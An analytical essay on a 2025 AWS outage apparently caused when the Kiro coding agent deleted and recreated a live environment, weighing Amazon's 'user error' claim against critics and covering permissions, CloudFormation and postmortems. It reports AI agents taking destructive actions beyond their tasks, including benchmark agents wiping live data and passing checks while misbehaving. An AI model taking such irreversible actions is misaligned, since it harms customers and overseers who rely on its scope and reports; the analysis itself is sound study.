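Amazon made its case in short statements to the press. Put together, they amount to roughly this:

1. AWS carries out a request only if the role behind it has the necessary permission.
2. The engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected". A correctly configured role would not have included permission to delete this environment.
3. With a correct role, AWS would therefore have refused the deletion, whatever tool proposed it.
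4. With the faulty role, "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action" could have led to the same outage.
5. So the role caused the outage and is the thing to fix. That the tool happened to be an AI was a "coincidence".

Much of Amazon's view is right. Suppose an engineer means to delete a test copy but types the command in the wrong window. If the engineer's role covers only the test copy, AWS returns an error, but if it also covers production, customers lose the service. A script containing the wrong name would do the same damage without any AI. Permissions can also stop people who intend harm. AWS describes a security incident in which an intruder's attempted changes failed because the account lacked the permissions for them. The same control should stop an AI agent from making a mistaken change outside its permissions.

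Some outside engineers take a similar view. Middleton, the Veradigm engineer, told TechTarget that "AI or not", nobody should have that much access without peer review. His comment supports Amazon's view that the role was misconfigured, but it also points to a second missing control, peer review.

The weakest premise is that a correct role would have blocked the deletion. Amazon has not published the role or the task. If the engineer was supposed to repair the live service, even a well-designed role might have needed permission to delete parts of it, because engineers often fix a broken server by replacing it. "Broader than expected" could mean that somebody set the role up wrongly, or that the engineer misunderstood a role that was set up as intended. Amazon's word "misconfigured" suggests a wrong setup, while its spokesperson's remark to the columnist on longform.social, that the engineer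 believed the privileges were narrower, fits either reading. A misunderstanding alone would be weak evidence that a correct role would have blocked the command. Still, Amazon has seen the role, unlike outsiders, and a company that sells access controls has little to gain from inventing a mistake in its own.

### Why engineers would rather fix the role than the model

Amazon's position also makes good engineering sense, because permissions can be checked exactly, unlike a language model's judgement. AWS staff explained this in two blog posts in the months after the outage.

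In AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, Hadarean and Tristan describe Cedar, a language for writing rules about who or what may perform an action. Cedar always gives the same answer to the same request. In one example, a shop gives bulk discounts only to platinum customers who order at least 50 items. Even if an AI agent misreads the customer's message or makes up a reason for an exception, the rule blocks a discount on 30 items.

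Software can also translate such rules into mathematical formulas and find mistakes that people miss. Hadarean and Tristan give the example of a discount rule that excludes limited-edition products. Someone edits it so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200. An order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule excluded, now gets the discount, even though the added condition seems to make the rule stricter. Their analysis tool reports that the new rule is more permissive. AWS uses the same kind of reasoning in IAM Access Analyzer, which checks access policies. Such a check might have exposed the excess permissions in the engineer's role before anyone used it, if someone had written down what the role was supposed to allow.

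Nobody can check a model this way because, as AWS warns customers, the same prompt can produce different outcomes. A team could watch Kiro handle a thousand repairs without a bad deletion and still have no guarantee about the next one. Telling the model to be careful offers limited protection. Three AWS security specialists write in *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* that an agent instructed to respect a boundary "has no reliable mechanism to enforce" it. They recommend placing the limits outside the model, where its mistakes can't override them.

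This is sound advice about what to fix first, since a team may be able to repair a role in an afternoon but can't make a model reliable. But how easily a team can fix a problem doesn't show how much that problem contributed to the accident. The advice also assumes that models will sometimes propose harmful actions. Hadarean and Tristan tell companies to treat the model as "an untrusted actor", which implies that its behavior can contribute to an accident.

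### The argument from responsibility

The term "user error" also assigns responsibility to the user. As of June 2026, the security page in Kiro's documentation says, "You are responsible for all actions performed by Kiro." The wording may have been different in December 2025.

Holding engineers responsible for what their agents do is a reasonable rule, because somebody has to answer for the result and a program can't. The engineer decides to use Kiro, chooses its approval settings and supplies the credentials. If engineers could blame the agent for a bad command, they would have less reason to read the next approval prompt.

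However, the party responsible for damage may not be the one that caused it, and anyone choosing safeguards needs to know the cause. The same page in Kiro's documentation that makes customers responsible for Kiro's actions also lists ways the agent itself can go wrong. It may interpret requests "in unexpected ways", so that a request to clean up old files leads to the loss of important configuration files.

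The line in the documentation also divides responsibility between Amazon, as the maker of Kiro, and its customers. In December Amazon was both maker and customer. The user was its own employee, working with a role that the company controlled, so blaming the user moves the blame from one part of Amazon to another. If a colleague had set up that role, the engineer's only error may have been trusting that its permissions were as narrow as they should have been.

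AWS's own security specialists warn in *Four security principles* that if people have to approve every action, they start approving by reflex, and liability shifts to humans "placed in a position to fail". Whether that happened in December depends on what Kiro asked the engineer, which AWS would not disclose.

### Necessary conditions and root causes

A necessary condition of an event is something without which the event would not have happened. Suppose a tenant starts running a bath, goes to answer the phone and forgets about it. Hair has clogged the bath's overflow drain, so water comes through the ceiling of the flat below. The flood would not have happened if the drain had been clear or if the tenant had turned off the tap. The clogged drain and the running tap were therefore both necessary conditions. Neither was enough alone, since a clogged drain does no harm while the bath is empty.

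Amazon may be right that a correctly configured role would have prevented the outage, and that any person or tool using the misconfigured role could have caused it. Even so, Kiro's actions are still relevant to explaining what happened.

A root cause is the underlying fault that investigators choose to fix so that the event does not happen again. The test for necessary conditions rarely settles which fault to choose, because it usually picks out several. If a flat floods because a tenant forgot a tap and the drain was clogged, the landlord would sensibly choose the drain, since people will always forget taps. But if the same tenant had flooded the flat three times while neighbours with equally clogged drains never had, the landlord might also want to talk to the tenant.

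Amazon applies the test only to the role. If the Financial Times's sources are right that Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment, that choice also passes, because Cost Explorer would have stayed up if Kiro had proposed a smaller repair, even with the faulty role. The missing review may pass too, but this is less certain because a second engineer might have approved the plan.

Amazon could reply that people and programs will always make mistakes in a large company, and that controls exist to catch them. When a mistake gets through, the useful finding is that a control failed. Many engineers write postmortems this way because it leads to repairs and keeps colleagues from hiding their errors. But the lack of peer review was also a failed control, so by this reasoning Amazon should list it as a cause alongside the misconfigured role. The same reasoning would also clear AI of almost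 any accident, because one can nearly always think of a control that would have prevented it.

Amazon's later account of another incident suggests that it uses the word "cause" narrowly. In March 2026, responding to reports about outages of its retail site, Amazon acknowledged that one incident had involved an AI tool. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool drew from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon nevertheless described the cause as "unrelated to AI", on the grounds that its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. Most people would count the AI's wrong advice as part of the cause, but Amazon seems to reserve the word for the control that should have limited the damage. If it used the word in the same way about Cost Explorer, its claim is probably true but doesn't settle whether Kiro made a bad decision.

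### "Any developer tool" and "coincidence"

Amazon is right that the same issue could occur with any developer tool. But for the tool to have made no difference, a person or an ordinary script given the same task and role would also have to have been about as likely to delete the environment.

"Coincidence" can mean two things here. Amazon may mean that the fault in the role had nothing to do with AI and could have affected anyone using the role. That is plausible, since people can misconfigure a role without Kiro. Or Amazon may mean that the outage itself had nothing to do with AI. That is much harder to accept if Kiro proposed the deletion. It would still be true if the engineer had been about to do the same thing by hand, but Amazon has not claimed that.

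AWS's own security advice counts against this broader reading. *Four security principles* warns that excessive privileges "carry more potential for unintended consequences" when an agent has them. It adds that people pause or ask someone when a situation looks unusual, whereas agents may not notice that it is unusual. If a broad role is more dangerous when an agent uses it, the kind of tool matters even in an accident that starts with a faulty role. Anoop Deoras, AWS's director of applied science for agentic AI, sounded more concerned than the press office when asked about agents in production without proper guardrails. "We may be flying blind", he said, as Lichtenberg reported in *‘We may be flying blind’* (2026).

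In December 2026, AWS previewed separate identities for individual agents, according to KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026). This fits Amazon's view that the fix belongs in permissions, but it fits less well with the idea that an agent is just another developer tool, since tools such as text editors don't get their own identities.

None of this proves that Kiro was more likely than a person to delete the environment, since careful people also delete the wrong things. We also can't tell from general warnings about agents what Kiro did that day.

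### The evidence Amazon would need

These objections do not rule out the permission fault. Amazon admits it, the way AWS handles requests explains how it could have led to the outage, and narrowing the role would have been worthwhile even if Kiro had never existed. But Amazon has not published the evidence needed to support the claim that the tool made no difference.

The Decoder also relays Amazon's comment that it had not seen evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. How much weight this deserves depends on whether anyone had looked for such evidence. A proper comparison would count the harmful mistakes per thousand changes made with and without an agent, on tasks of similar difficulty. It would also record how severe the mistakes were, because an agent that makes mistakes as rarely as a person would still be more dangerous if its mistakes deleted whole environments. Amazon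 may have the logs for such a study, but it has released no figures.

An internal paper from Amazon's retail business, written in March 2026 and covered by Fortune, further complicates the comment. It at first listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a trend of incidents, but Amazon later deleted that reference. Amazon says publicly that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code, so the deletion may have corrected a mistake. The paper came after Amazon's comment and concerned a different part of the company. It suggests, at most, that some people inside Amazon suspected a pattern.

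The critics have no error rates either, and one outage isn't enough to estimate them. Knowing how Amazon's engineers normally repaired the same fault by hand would help in judging the December case. If they routinely deleted and rebuilt the environment, "coincidence" would be close to the truth.

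## The view that the agent's own choice caused the outage

The Financial Times's sources began their explanation with Kiro's decision that deleting and recreating the environment was the best course. Amazon's explanation starts a step later, when AWS checked the role's permissions. On the sources' account, those permissions explain why the deletion succeeded, but Kiro's choice explains why it was attempted.

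If engineers had worked under the overly broad role for months without trouble, the agent's command was what changed that day, which would strengthen this view. Amazon has not disclosed how long the role's permissions had been too broad.

### The critics' case

Flyingpenguin's *AWS in Panic Mode to Coverup AI Caused Outage* says that calling the agent's action a user error "is like calling a car crash 'road error.'" The comparison holds in part, because a bad road and a bad driver can both contribute to a crash. But the post also describes Kiro as "autonomously misconfiguring production infrastructure", which confuses the agent's action with Amazon's misconfiguration of the role's permissions. Nobody has reported that Kiro set those permissions.

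flyingpenguin further argues that the role can't have been misconfigured, since employees said Amazon routinely gave its AI tools the operator's permissions. That doesn't follow. Kiro could have received the engineer's permissions exactly as Amazon intended while the engineer's own role was too broad by mistake.

Quinn is more measured. He accuses Amazon of damaging its own engineers' reputation to avoid conceding that Kiro may have contributed to the outage. But he doesn't think AI coding tools are uniquely dangerous, and he says he hasn't used Kiro at scale. A critic can therefore think Kiro's choice contributed to this outage without thinking that agents are generally worse than people.

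### The argument from foreseeability

A senior AWS employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable", according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*. If the employee was right, and people who knew the coding tool expected it to choose a destructive repair sooner or later, Amazon's description of the tool's involvement as a "coincidence" looks weaker.

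Amazon itself warns of such risks in its documentation for the terminal version of Kiro. It says the agent could interpret requests in unexpected ways and could delete AWS resources, "potentially affecting production environments". In one of its examples, a user asks Kiro to "fix security issues" and the agent changes permissions in a way that exposes sensitive data. The request is reasonable and the action fits its wording, but the result is the opposite of what the user wanted.

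Amazon adds that the risks are much greater when a user has turned off the confirmation prompts. It advises users to back up important data before turning them off and to watch everything the agent does. This advice shows that Amazon has considered that its agent might delete something important.

However, the page dates from June 2026, six months after the outage, and Amazon may have added the warnings in response. Companies also warn about many things that rarely happen, so the warnings don't establish that the agent's choice caused this outage.

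The employee's remark also has limits as evidence. It came after the event, when most accidents look foreseeable, and it covered two incidents involving different tools. The employee also said that engineers had let the AI work without intervention. The foreseeable mistake may therefore have been leaving the agent unsupervised, which would implicate the people and rules around Kiro at least as much as the agent's choice. A warning the employee wrote before December would be stronger evidence.

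### Why deletion can look like a normal repair

Deleting a live service to fix it can make sense in the cloud, where engineers often describe a whole system in text files and software builds the system from them. With this practice, called infrastructure as code, engineers can use the same files to rebuild a system that has been deleted.

CloudFormation is AWS's own tool for deleting and recreating an environment. Only Quinn has named it as the tool involved in December, and he gives no source, so Kiro may have used something else. AWS's *Managing Amazon resources as a single unit with Amazon CloudFormation stacks* explains that CloudFormation is available to customers in mainland China, so his account is possible. Either way, CloudFormation illustrates well what the process involves.

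The text file is called a template. An example template in AWS's *How CloudFormation works* describes one server, specifying the machine type, the software image the server starts from, a 20-gigabyte disk and the key engineers need to log in. CloudFormation reads the template, creates the resources it describes and then manages them as a group, called a stack.

This makes rebuilding an attractive way to fix problems in a test environment. Instead of spending an afternoon searching for one wrong setting, an engineer can delete the stack and create a clean copy without finding the fault. Little is lost, because the test data usually doesn't matter.

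AWS offers this repair as a feature of Elastic Beanstalk, its service for setting up and running customers' web applications. The service has a rebuild button for environments that have become unusable because somebody changed their parts by hand. According to AWS's *RebuildEnvironment*, the equivalent command "Deletes and recreates all of the AWS resources" in an environment, which is almost the wording the newspaper's sources used about Kiro. Nothing public indicates that Cost Explorer runs on Elastic Beanstalk, but the resemblance shows that the phrase is ordinary engineering language. AWS's *Rebuilding Elastic Beanstalk environments* also warns that the rebuild deletes an attached database and that the new one won't contain the old data.

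Advice to delete and start over is also easy to find. In *SAM ROLLBACK_COMPLETE state can't be updated*, a question on AWS's support forum, a developer's first attempt to set up file storage and a message queue failed because the developer's role lacked permission to create the queue. CloudFormation removed what it had already created and left a stack that nobody could update. The answer calls deleting and recreating the stack the "most straightforward approach" and supplies the command.

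That was good advice because the stack had never worked and held nothing of value. The same command with a different stack name could delete a live service. The answer also includes a less destructive option, which is to leave the old stack alone and create a new one under another name.

Language models learn from public text, which presumably includes many exchanges like this one. A model may therefore propose a rebuild because rebuilding is so often the right answer, without checking whether customers depend on what it is about to delete. This is a guess about Kiro, but later tests of other coding agents make it reasonable.

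*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a test of whether coding agents stay within the limits of their tasks, found that agents tend to act before they have read what they need. On system tasks, agents changed the surrounding environment in ways they shouldn't have in up to 53 percent of runs, for instance by installing extra software. Most of these changes were far milder than deleting a service. The agents often still appeared to complete their tasks, so checking only the end result would have missed the problem.

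*InfraBench* (2026), which tests agents on running and repairing computer systems, recorded behaviour closer to what the newspaper's sources described. In one case, an agent deleted live data belonging to a copy of a Cassandra database, which stores its data on several machines. In another, an agent wiped a machine to force it to rejoin its group after a network fault. Both actions are the same kind of repair as a rebuild, used on something that was still in service. They were uncommon. Reviewers flagged only three destructive file operations in the logs of 515 trials, though their records are incomplete and the true number could be higher.

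Vague instructions add to the risk because the agent has to guess which system the user means and what it is allowed to do. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) notes that a single command with the wrong scope can seriously damage a live system, and lists accidents with agents from several other companies.

### How CloudFormation changes and deletes a stack

An engineer who wants to alter a running stack edits the template and submits the new version. CloudFormation compares it with the old one and changes only the resources that differ. According to AWS's *Understand update behaviors of stack resources*, one of three things then happens to each of these resources:

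- CloudFormation changes it while it keeps running.
- CloudFormation changes it with some interruption, as with certain server settings.
- CloudFormation replaces it. It usually creates the new resource first, points the rest of the stack to it, and then deletes the old one.

Small edits can trigger a replacement. If an engineer changes a managed database's port, the number other programs use to connect to it, CloudFormation creates a new database and deletes the old one. AWS advises customers to back up the data beforehand and restore it to the new database afterwards. An engineer who doesn't know that changing the port replaces the database could lose the data.

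Deleting a CloudFormation stack removes every resource in it unless the template marks the resource for keeping. Nobody can stop the deletion once it has begun, according to AWS's *Delete a stack from the CloudFormation console*. An engineer watching an agent's terminal could notice a mistaken deletion just after it started and have no way to cancel it.

When CloudFormation replaces a part during an update, the old part usually stays until the new one exists. If somebody deletes a whole stack and then recreates it, customers lose the service until the process finishes. Quinn's phrase "teardown-and-replace" could describe either procedure, but "delete and recreate" sounds more like the second. AWS tells customers they don't need to delete a stack to change it. If Kiro did delete a whole stack to repair one fault, it picked a much more drastic method than most repairs require.

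CloudFormation has several protections against such accidents. The table covers three of them.

| Protection | What it does | Default | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change set | Shows what an update would add, alter, replace or delete | Optional | An engineer can skip it and update directly |
| Termination protection | Makes any attempt to delete the stack fail | Off | An update can still delete or replace parts of the stack |
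| Deletion policy | Keeps a resource, or saves a copy of it, when its stack is deleted | Delete, though CloudFormation first saves a copy of many managed databases | Does not apply when an update replaces the resource |

AWS's *Protect CloudFormation stacks from being deleted* confirms that termination protection is off by default. Luis Colon, a developer advocate for CloudFormation at AWS, writes that it suits networks that seldom change, but that a team whose application changes often would have to keep switching it off and on. He recommends deletion policies for anything that holds data, at least until the team is sure it won't lose something valuable.

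The exception for databases in the last row is important because even a careless deletion may leave the data recoverable. AWS's *DeletionPolicy attribute*, in a version from before the outage, explains that CloudFormation saves a copy of many managed databases by default before it deletes them. But the copy doesn't keep the service running, and somebody still has to restore the database from it.

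### A hypothetical rebuild

The following example is invented. It shows how a rebuild can fix the original fault and still take a service down for hours.

A small company lets its customers view their past orders on a website. One stack contains a web server, a database with five years of orders, and access settings that let the server reach the database. An engineer changes an access setting by hand and accidentally blocks the server. The website shows an error message instead of the orders.

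The engineer asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads the error and finds that the live settings don't match the template. It could correct the one wrong setting in a minute, but instead it deletes the stack and recreates it from the template.

| Part | What the rebuild restores | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Web server | A new server of the same type, with the software that the template installs | Logs, and any files that someone added by hand |
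| Access settings | The settings in the template, including the correct version of the broken one | Any useful changes that engineers had made by hand |
| Database | An empty database of the right type and size | Five years of orders, unless there is a copy |

The repair restored the server's connection to the database and cleared the error message, but every customer now sees an empty list of orders. An agent that tests only whether the page loads could still report success.

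Recreating the stack might take twenty minutes. The time needed for the rest depends on whether CloudFormation saved a copy of the data before the deletion. If it did, the engineers can create a database from that copy and connect the server to it. If it didn't, they need an older backup and have to find the orders placed since that backup in another source.

If they have to reload four terabytes of orders from files at 200 megabytes per second, the transfer takes about five and a half hours. Other programs may also need attention if they still look for the old server, since the new one has a different identifier. Somebody has to notice the empty lists and find the files before the transfer starts, and check the totals afterwards, so recovery from a mistake made in the morning can easily last into the night.

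Reloading billing data might likewise account for some of the 13 hours that Cost Explorer was down, but the real reason is not public.

### Permission and judgement

The obvious reply to this view is that Kiro did only what it was allowed to do. If its role permitted the deletion, the person who set up the role made the mistake.

This reply confuses permission to do something with a reason to do it. A vet's licence permits putting an animal down, but the vet still has to choose a suitable treatment, and the owner of a dog put down for a sprained leg wouldn't accept the licence as a justification. Similarly, a role that allows an agent to delete a service normally also allows it to read the settings or restart a server, so the role doesn't explain why the agent picked one of these actions over the others.

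"Judgement" and "choice" here mean only that the model, given the information it had, produced a deletion command when it could have produced a different one. Engineers can ask whether the command was a good one without deciding whether Kiro thinks.

*The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes a real case in which agents had dangerous permissions and chose harmless targets. Three developers on one team had turned off their agents' approval prompts because the interruptions slowed them down. Their machines held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted production database tables. In both cases, the tables were temporary ones that the developer had recently created and meant to rebuild, and the company lost no data.

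Apparently nothing in the set-up would have stopped those agents from deleting a table that customers needed. The deletions were harmless because of what the agents deleted. If Kiro had similar freedom in December, its choice of what to delete may likewise have determined whether the result was a tidy-up or an outage.

The paper, however, draws a lesson closer to Amazon's. It treats the combination of production access, the power to delete and the lack of an independent check as the weakness, since another task could have ended differently. The case shows that poor choices by an agent and overly broad permissions are separate problems, and that a company can have both, but as a single anonymised anecdote it can't show how often agents choose well.

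The outage alone doesn't prove that the agent chose badly. Rebuilding the environment may have been sensible if it was already broken beyond repair. If Cost Explorer was working and had one small fault, deleting the environment was a poor choice, however broad the role's permissions were.

### Who chose the deletion

This view depends on Kiro having made the choice, and the evidence for that is second-hand. The newspaper's sources said that Kiro "determined" what to do. They may have taken this from the session record, which would probably include the agent's explanation of its plan, or they may have been summarising a longer exchange in which the engineer had a larger part.

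Suppose the engineer wrote, "This environment is a mess, just rebuild it." Kiro would then have been following the engineer's plan, and the choice would mostly be the engineer's. Kiro could still deserve criticism if it saw signs that the environment was live and didn't mention them. If the engineer asked Kiro only to fix the fault and Kiro came up with the deletion on its own, the critics' case is much stronger.

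Whether the choice was Kiro's alone also depends on how the plan was approved. An engineer who read and accepted the plan shares the choice, but one who had turned off the prompts may never have seen it. The session record would probably show which happened. It would also show what Kiro had read before it acted, including whether the environment's name or settings marked it as production. flyingpenguin complains that Amazon has published no timeline and no explanation of what Kiro did, and this complaint is fair.

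## The view that Amazon's rules and incentives were at fault

Some critics argue that, weeks before the engineer opened Kiro, Amazon had already organised its engineers' work in a way that made such an accident likely, whoever the engineer was. The company urged engineers to use AI tools, measured whether they did, and steered them towards Kiro, which had only just left preview. An engineer who left a repair to Kiro was therefore working much as the company wanted. Amazon also gave the agent whatever permissions its user had, and was cutting thousands of jobs.

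This view can be true even if the role was faulty or the agent made a bad choice, because it is meant to explain why nobody caught either problem. The evidence about Amazon's policies is mostly good, but the evidence that they led to the December deletion is much weaker.

### The adoption target

Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, according to a Financial Times report summarised in TelecomLive's *Amazon wants 80% of its developers to use AI for coding*. Employees told the newspaper that the company was closely tracking adoption. Business Insider later saw an internal document about this tracking. The retail division recorded how engineers adopted AI, how often they used it and whether their measurable output rose, according to People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*.

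The target alone gave engineers little incentive to let an agent work on a live service, as happened in December, because they could meet it each week by having an AI tool write one short function. It is also unclear when Amazon set the target. The newspaper reported it in February 2026, two months after the outage.

Tracking employees' AI use may push it higher than the target does. In May 2026, Retail Gazette's *Amazon staff reportedly use internal AI tool to inflate usage metrics* relayed a report that some employees were giving unnecessary tasks to MeshClaw, an internal tool for building agents, to raise their token consumption (the amount of text their AI tools processed). An employee quoted in PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* complained that tracking "creates perverse incentives". Amazon told PYMNTS that it has no central mandate to use AI tools, tracks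 tokens to understand cost and efficiency, and doesn't encourage managers to judge developers by their token use.

Both accounts could be true. A company can set an overall target without ordering any particular engineer to use AI, and a manager can treat a usage chart as a ranking whatever head office intended. If the reports are right, measuring AI use changed how some people at Amazon worked. But the reports describe the spring of 2026, after the outage, and someone who only wanted to raise their usage figures would sensibly pick a harmless task rather than the repair of a billing tool.

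### The preference for Kiro

The strongest evidence about Amazon's policies concerns Kiro, because Amazon confirmed it. On 25 November 2025, about three weeks before the outage, Reuters' *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows* (2025) described an internal memo from two senior vice presidents, Peter DeSantis of AWS and Dave Treadwell of the retail business. They made Kiro Amazon's "recommended AI-native development tool" and told engineers that the company did not plan to support additional third-party tools. In October, Amazon had marked OpenAI's Codex "Do Not Use" after an assessment of roughly six months. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, briefly had the same label until a reporter asked about it.

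Many engineers objected. About 1,500 employees backed the formal adoption of Claude Code in an internal forum thread, according to a February 2026 Business Insider report summarised in Slashdot's *Amazon Engineers Want Claude Code*. Some pointed out that Amazon expected them to sell Claude Code to AWS customers while restricting their own use of it. Amazon said that roughly 70 percent of its software engineers used Kiro. The company relented in May 2026 and made Claude Code and then Codex available to staff, Tangermann reports in *Amazon Pushed Its Employees to Use Its In-House AI Coding Tool*. By then it put Kiro's share at 83 percent.

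A free choice of tools probably would not have prevented the Cost Explorer outage. Kiro runs on Anthropic's Claude models, so an engineer using Claude Code would probably have been working with a similar model in a different program. Claude Code has also been involved in an accident of this kind. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live environment, including years of course data, after a mistake in setting up a new laptop. The automation could no longer distinguish the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete.

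Another part of the memo gives the critics' view more support. Kiro had left preview only a week before the memo, and DeSantis and Treadwell asked engineers for feedback to improve it. Amazon's engineers were therefore partly test users of a new product, and some were trying it on systems that customers depended on.

Amazon also seems to have controlled which AI tools its engineers used more strictly than how they used them. TechRepublic's *Amazon Engineers Revolt Over AI Tool Restrictions* reports that teams needed formal approval to use an outside AI tool for production code. Yet by Rosner-Uddin's account, the engineers who let Kiro change Cost Explorer in December did not need a second person's approval. The two rules serve different purposes, since a company may restrict outside tools to protect its code or its own product, but Amazon evidently knew how to require approval for risky uses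 of AI.

### The job cuts and their timing

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon laid off roughly 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. The company had already cut more than 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023. Andy Jassy, the chief executive, wrote to staff in June 2025 that efficiency gains from AI would let Amazon employ fewer people. He attributed the October cuts to company culture instead and said Amazon needed to be "lean".

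Critics connect these cuts to the outage because, they argue, a smaller team has less time to watch an agent or check a colleague's permissions. But some of the events they cite happened too late to have contributed.

| Date | Event | Could it have influenced the outage? |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Jassy predicts a smaller workforce because of AI | Yes |
| October 2025 | Amazon cuts about 14,000 jobs and marks Codex "Do Not Use" | Yes |
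| November 2025 | Amazon makes Kiro its recommended tool | Yes |
| January 2026 | Amazon cuts another 16,000 jobs | No |
| February 2026 | The 80 percent target becomes public | Only if Amazon set it before the outage |
| May 2026 | Newspapers report that staff inflate their AI use | No, unless the habit was older |

The October cuts fell mostly on middle managers. Losing a manager can leave nobody to audit a team's roles, but it doesn't directly remove the engineers who would review a change. Nobody has reported whether the Cost Explorer team lost anyone.

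### "User error" and Amazon's guidance on postmortems

Amazon's public explanation began with the words "user error". In its published advice on investigating outages, the company recommends treating human error as a reason to keep asking questions.

AWS's *Why you should develop a correction of error (COE)* describes Amazon's process for investigating problems and says its purpose is not to find "whom to blame". To reach the root cause, investigators ask why the problem happened, then why that answer was true, and so on, usually about five times. Human error may point to a missing check or fail-safe, so investigators should "always ask why the human error was possible".

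Their example starts with a harmful action that somebody took because of a typo. The typo got through because nothing validated the command. Nothing validated it because the process didn't include validation, and the process didn't include it because the command-line program lacked the feature. By the fifth answer, the explanation no longer includes the person who made the typo, and the company has a program to fix.

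The same method applied to the December outage runs out of public answers quickly:

1. Why did customers lose Cost Explorer? According to the Financial Times's sources, Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment.
2. Why did AWS carry out the deletion? The engineer's role permitted it.
3. Why did the role permit it? Amazon blames a misconfiguration.
4. Why had nobody found the misconfiguration, and why could the change go ahead without a second approval? Amazon has not explained either.
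5. Why did the engineer leave the work to an agent? Amazon has not explained that either.

The view that Amazon's organisation was at fault consists mostly of guesses at the fourth and fifth answers in a "five whys" analysis. Amazon may know the real answers. AWS tells its customers that a correction of error (COE) report should explain any gap of more than 10 to 15 minutes in the timeline, count the affected customers and record how the team learned of the problem. If the internal postmortem on Cost Explorer follows that advice, it covers much of what is still publicly unknown about the 13-hour outage.

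AWS's *REL12-BP02 Perform post-incident analysis* warns against identifying only human error and then providing no training or automation to prevent it. Amazon avoided that mistake, even in a press statement rather than a postmortem, by naming the faulty role and announcing new safeguards. The same guidance warns against assigning blame, because people who fear blame stop talking openly. Amazon's public wording fits poorly with that advice. An AWS engineer who read "user error, not AI error" in the newspaper might hesitate to describe the next accident with Kiro in full.

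Even a COE done well can miss organisational causes, according to *Why I don't like "Correction of Error"*, a Surfing Complexity blog post published on 20 December 2025, before the Cost Explorer outage was public. The post argues that people who look for errors don't see how existing defects interact with the rest of a system, because an unexpected interaction isn't an error. The December outage may be an example. Using the recommended tool was not an error, nor was giving an agent its user's permissions, which was reportedly Amazon's normal practice. Rebuilding a broken environment is also an ordinary repair. A search for errors would identify the role, because it was the only thing that was plainly not as someone had intended.

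### Quinn's criticism of the response

Corey Quinn makes the best-known version of the complaint about incentives. His main evidence is how Amazon behaved after the outage. When AWS has an ordinary failure, Quinn writes, it posts a terse notice and, for serious failures, a summary of what went wrong. He can't recall it ever demanding that a newspaper correct its coverage of a routine disruption. When the Financial Times connected AI to outages, Amazon published two such demands in three weeks. Quinn concludes that the company works harder to defend its AI's reputation than its engineers'.

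He also sees a contradiction in Amazon promoting AI as a source of growth and telling staff to adopt it, then blaming a person for failing to supervise it when something breaks. Jassy reportedly told employees that AI would help AWS reach $600 billion in annual revenue by 2036, up from $128.7 billion in 2025. That gives Amazon an obvious financial reason to avoid linking Kiro to the outage.

The unusual posts may have a more innocent explanation. Outages don't usually produce headlines about a bot taking down AWS, and a company may respond sharply to an exaggerated headline like this one even when its account of the cause is honest. Amazon also never named the engineer, so the harm was to the reputation of its engineers as a group.

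Quinn wrongly describes Amazon's remedy as peer review for "AI-generated production changes". Amazon's post refers to peer review for production access in general and doesn't mention AI. His objection that the remedy depends on the people Amazon has been laying off still has some force, since reviewing takes time whoever or whatever proposed the change. But his evidence mostly concerns Amazon's motives in February and March. It gives readers a reason to distrust the phrase "user error" without showing that incentives caused anything in December.

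### The March 2026 retail outages

If the way Amazon organised its work was at fault, similar accidents should have happened elsewhere in the company. A series of failures at its retail site less than three months later is the closest thing to a test of this.

On 2 March 2026, customers saw wrong delivery times when they added items to their carts. Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders and recorded about 1.6 million website errors, according to a Business Insider report quoted in the forum post *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*. An internal review named the AI tool Q as one of the primary contributors.

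A larger failure followed on Thursday 5 March, when shoppers couldn't check out, see prices or open their account information for about six hours. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) notes that more than 22,000 people reported problems to Downdetector, a website that tracks outages. Amazon attributed the failure to "a software code deployment", the release of new or changed software. AllMind AI, in a summary of press reports, says North American orders fell 99 percent, a loss of about 6.3 million orders. Those figures are second-hand, but a site that can't take payments for six hours would lose a very large number of orders.

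The Financial Times counted four high-severity incidents in one week. Treadwell, who had signed the Kiro memo in November, wrote to staff that the site's availability "has not been good recently". He devoted part of the weekly retail technology meeting on 10 March to the failures.

Amazon deleted the reference to "Gen-AI assisted changes" from the internal briefing paper for that meeting, and the newspaper saw both versions. In the first version, Amazon staff described a "trend of incidents" since the third quarter of 2025 with a "high blast radius", meaning that the damage spread widely. According to Nolan, CNBC also reported the deletion.

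CNBC's account of Treadwell's own note, relayed by Roytburg, is more useful than the deleted line. Treadwell acknowledged that "best practices and safeguards" for using generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Three months after the Cost Explorer outage, a senior vice president was admitting that the company had pushed a technology faster than it had written the rules for it. He was responsible for retail, not AWS, but the Kiro memo he had signed applied to both.

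The reports differ on what the friction would be. According to the Financial Times, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes. Business Insider reported a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 of the most important retail systems. As NDTV describes it, engineers had to document each change and get two reviews before releasing it.

### Amazon's reply about March

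In its second rebuttal, published on 11 March, Amazon traced the one AI-related incident to an outdated wiki and ruled out AI-written code. It also denied that any of the incidents had involved AWS, and said that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools were false. Amazon told Canadian Occupational Safety, for *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, that the meeting was a regular weekly one and part of normal business.

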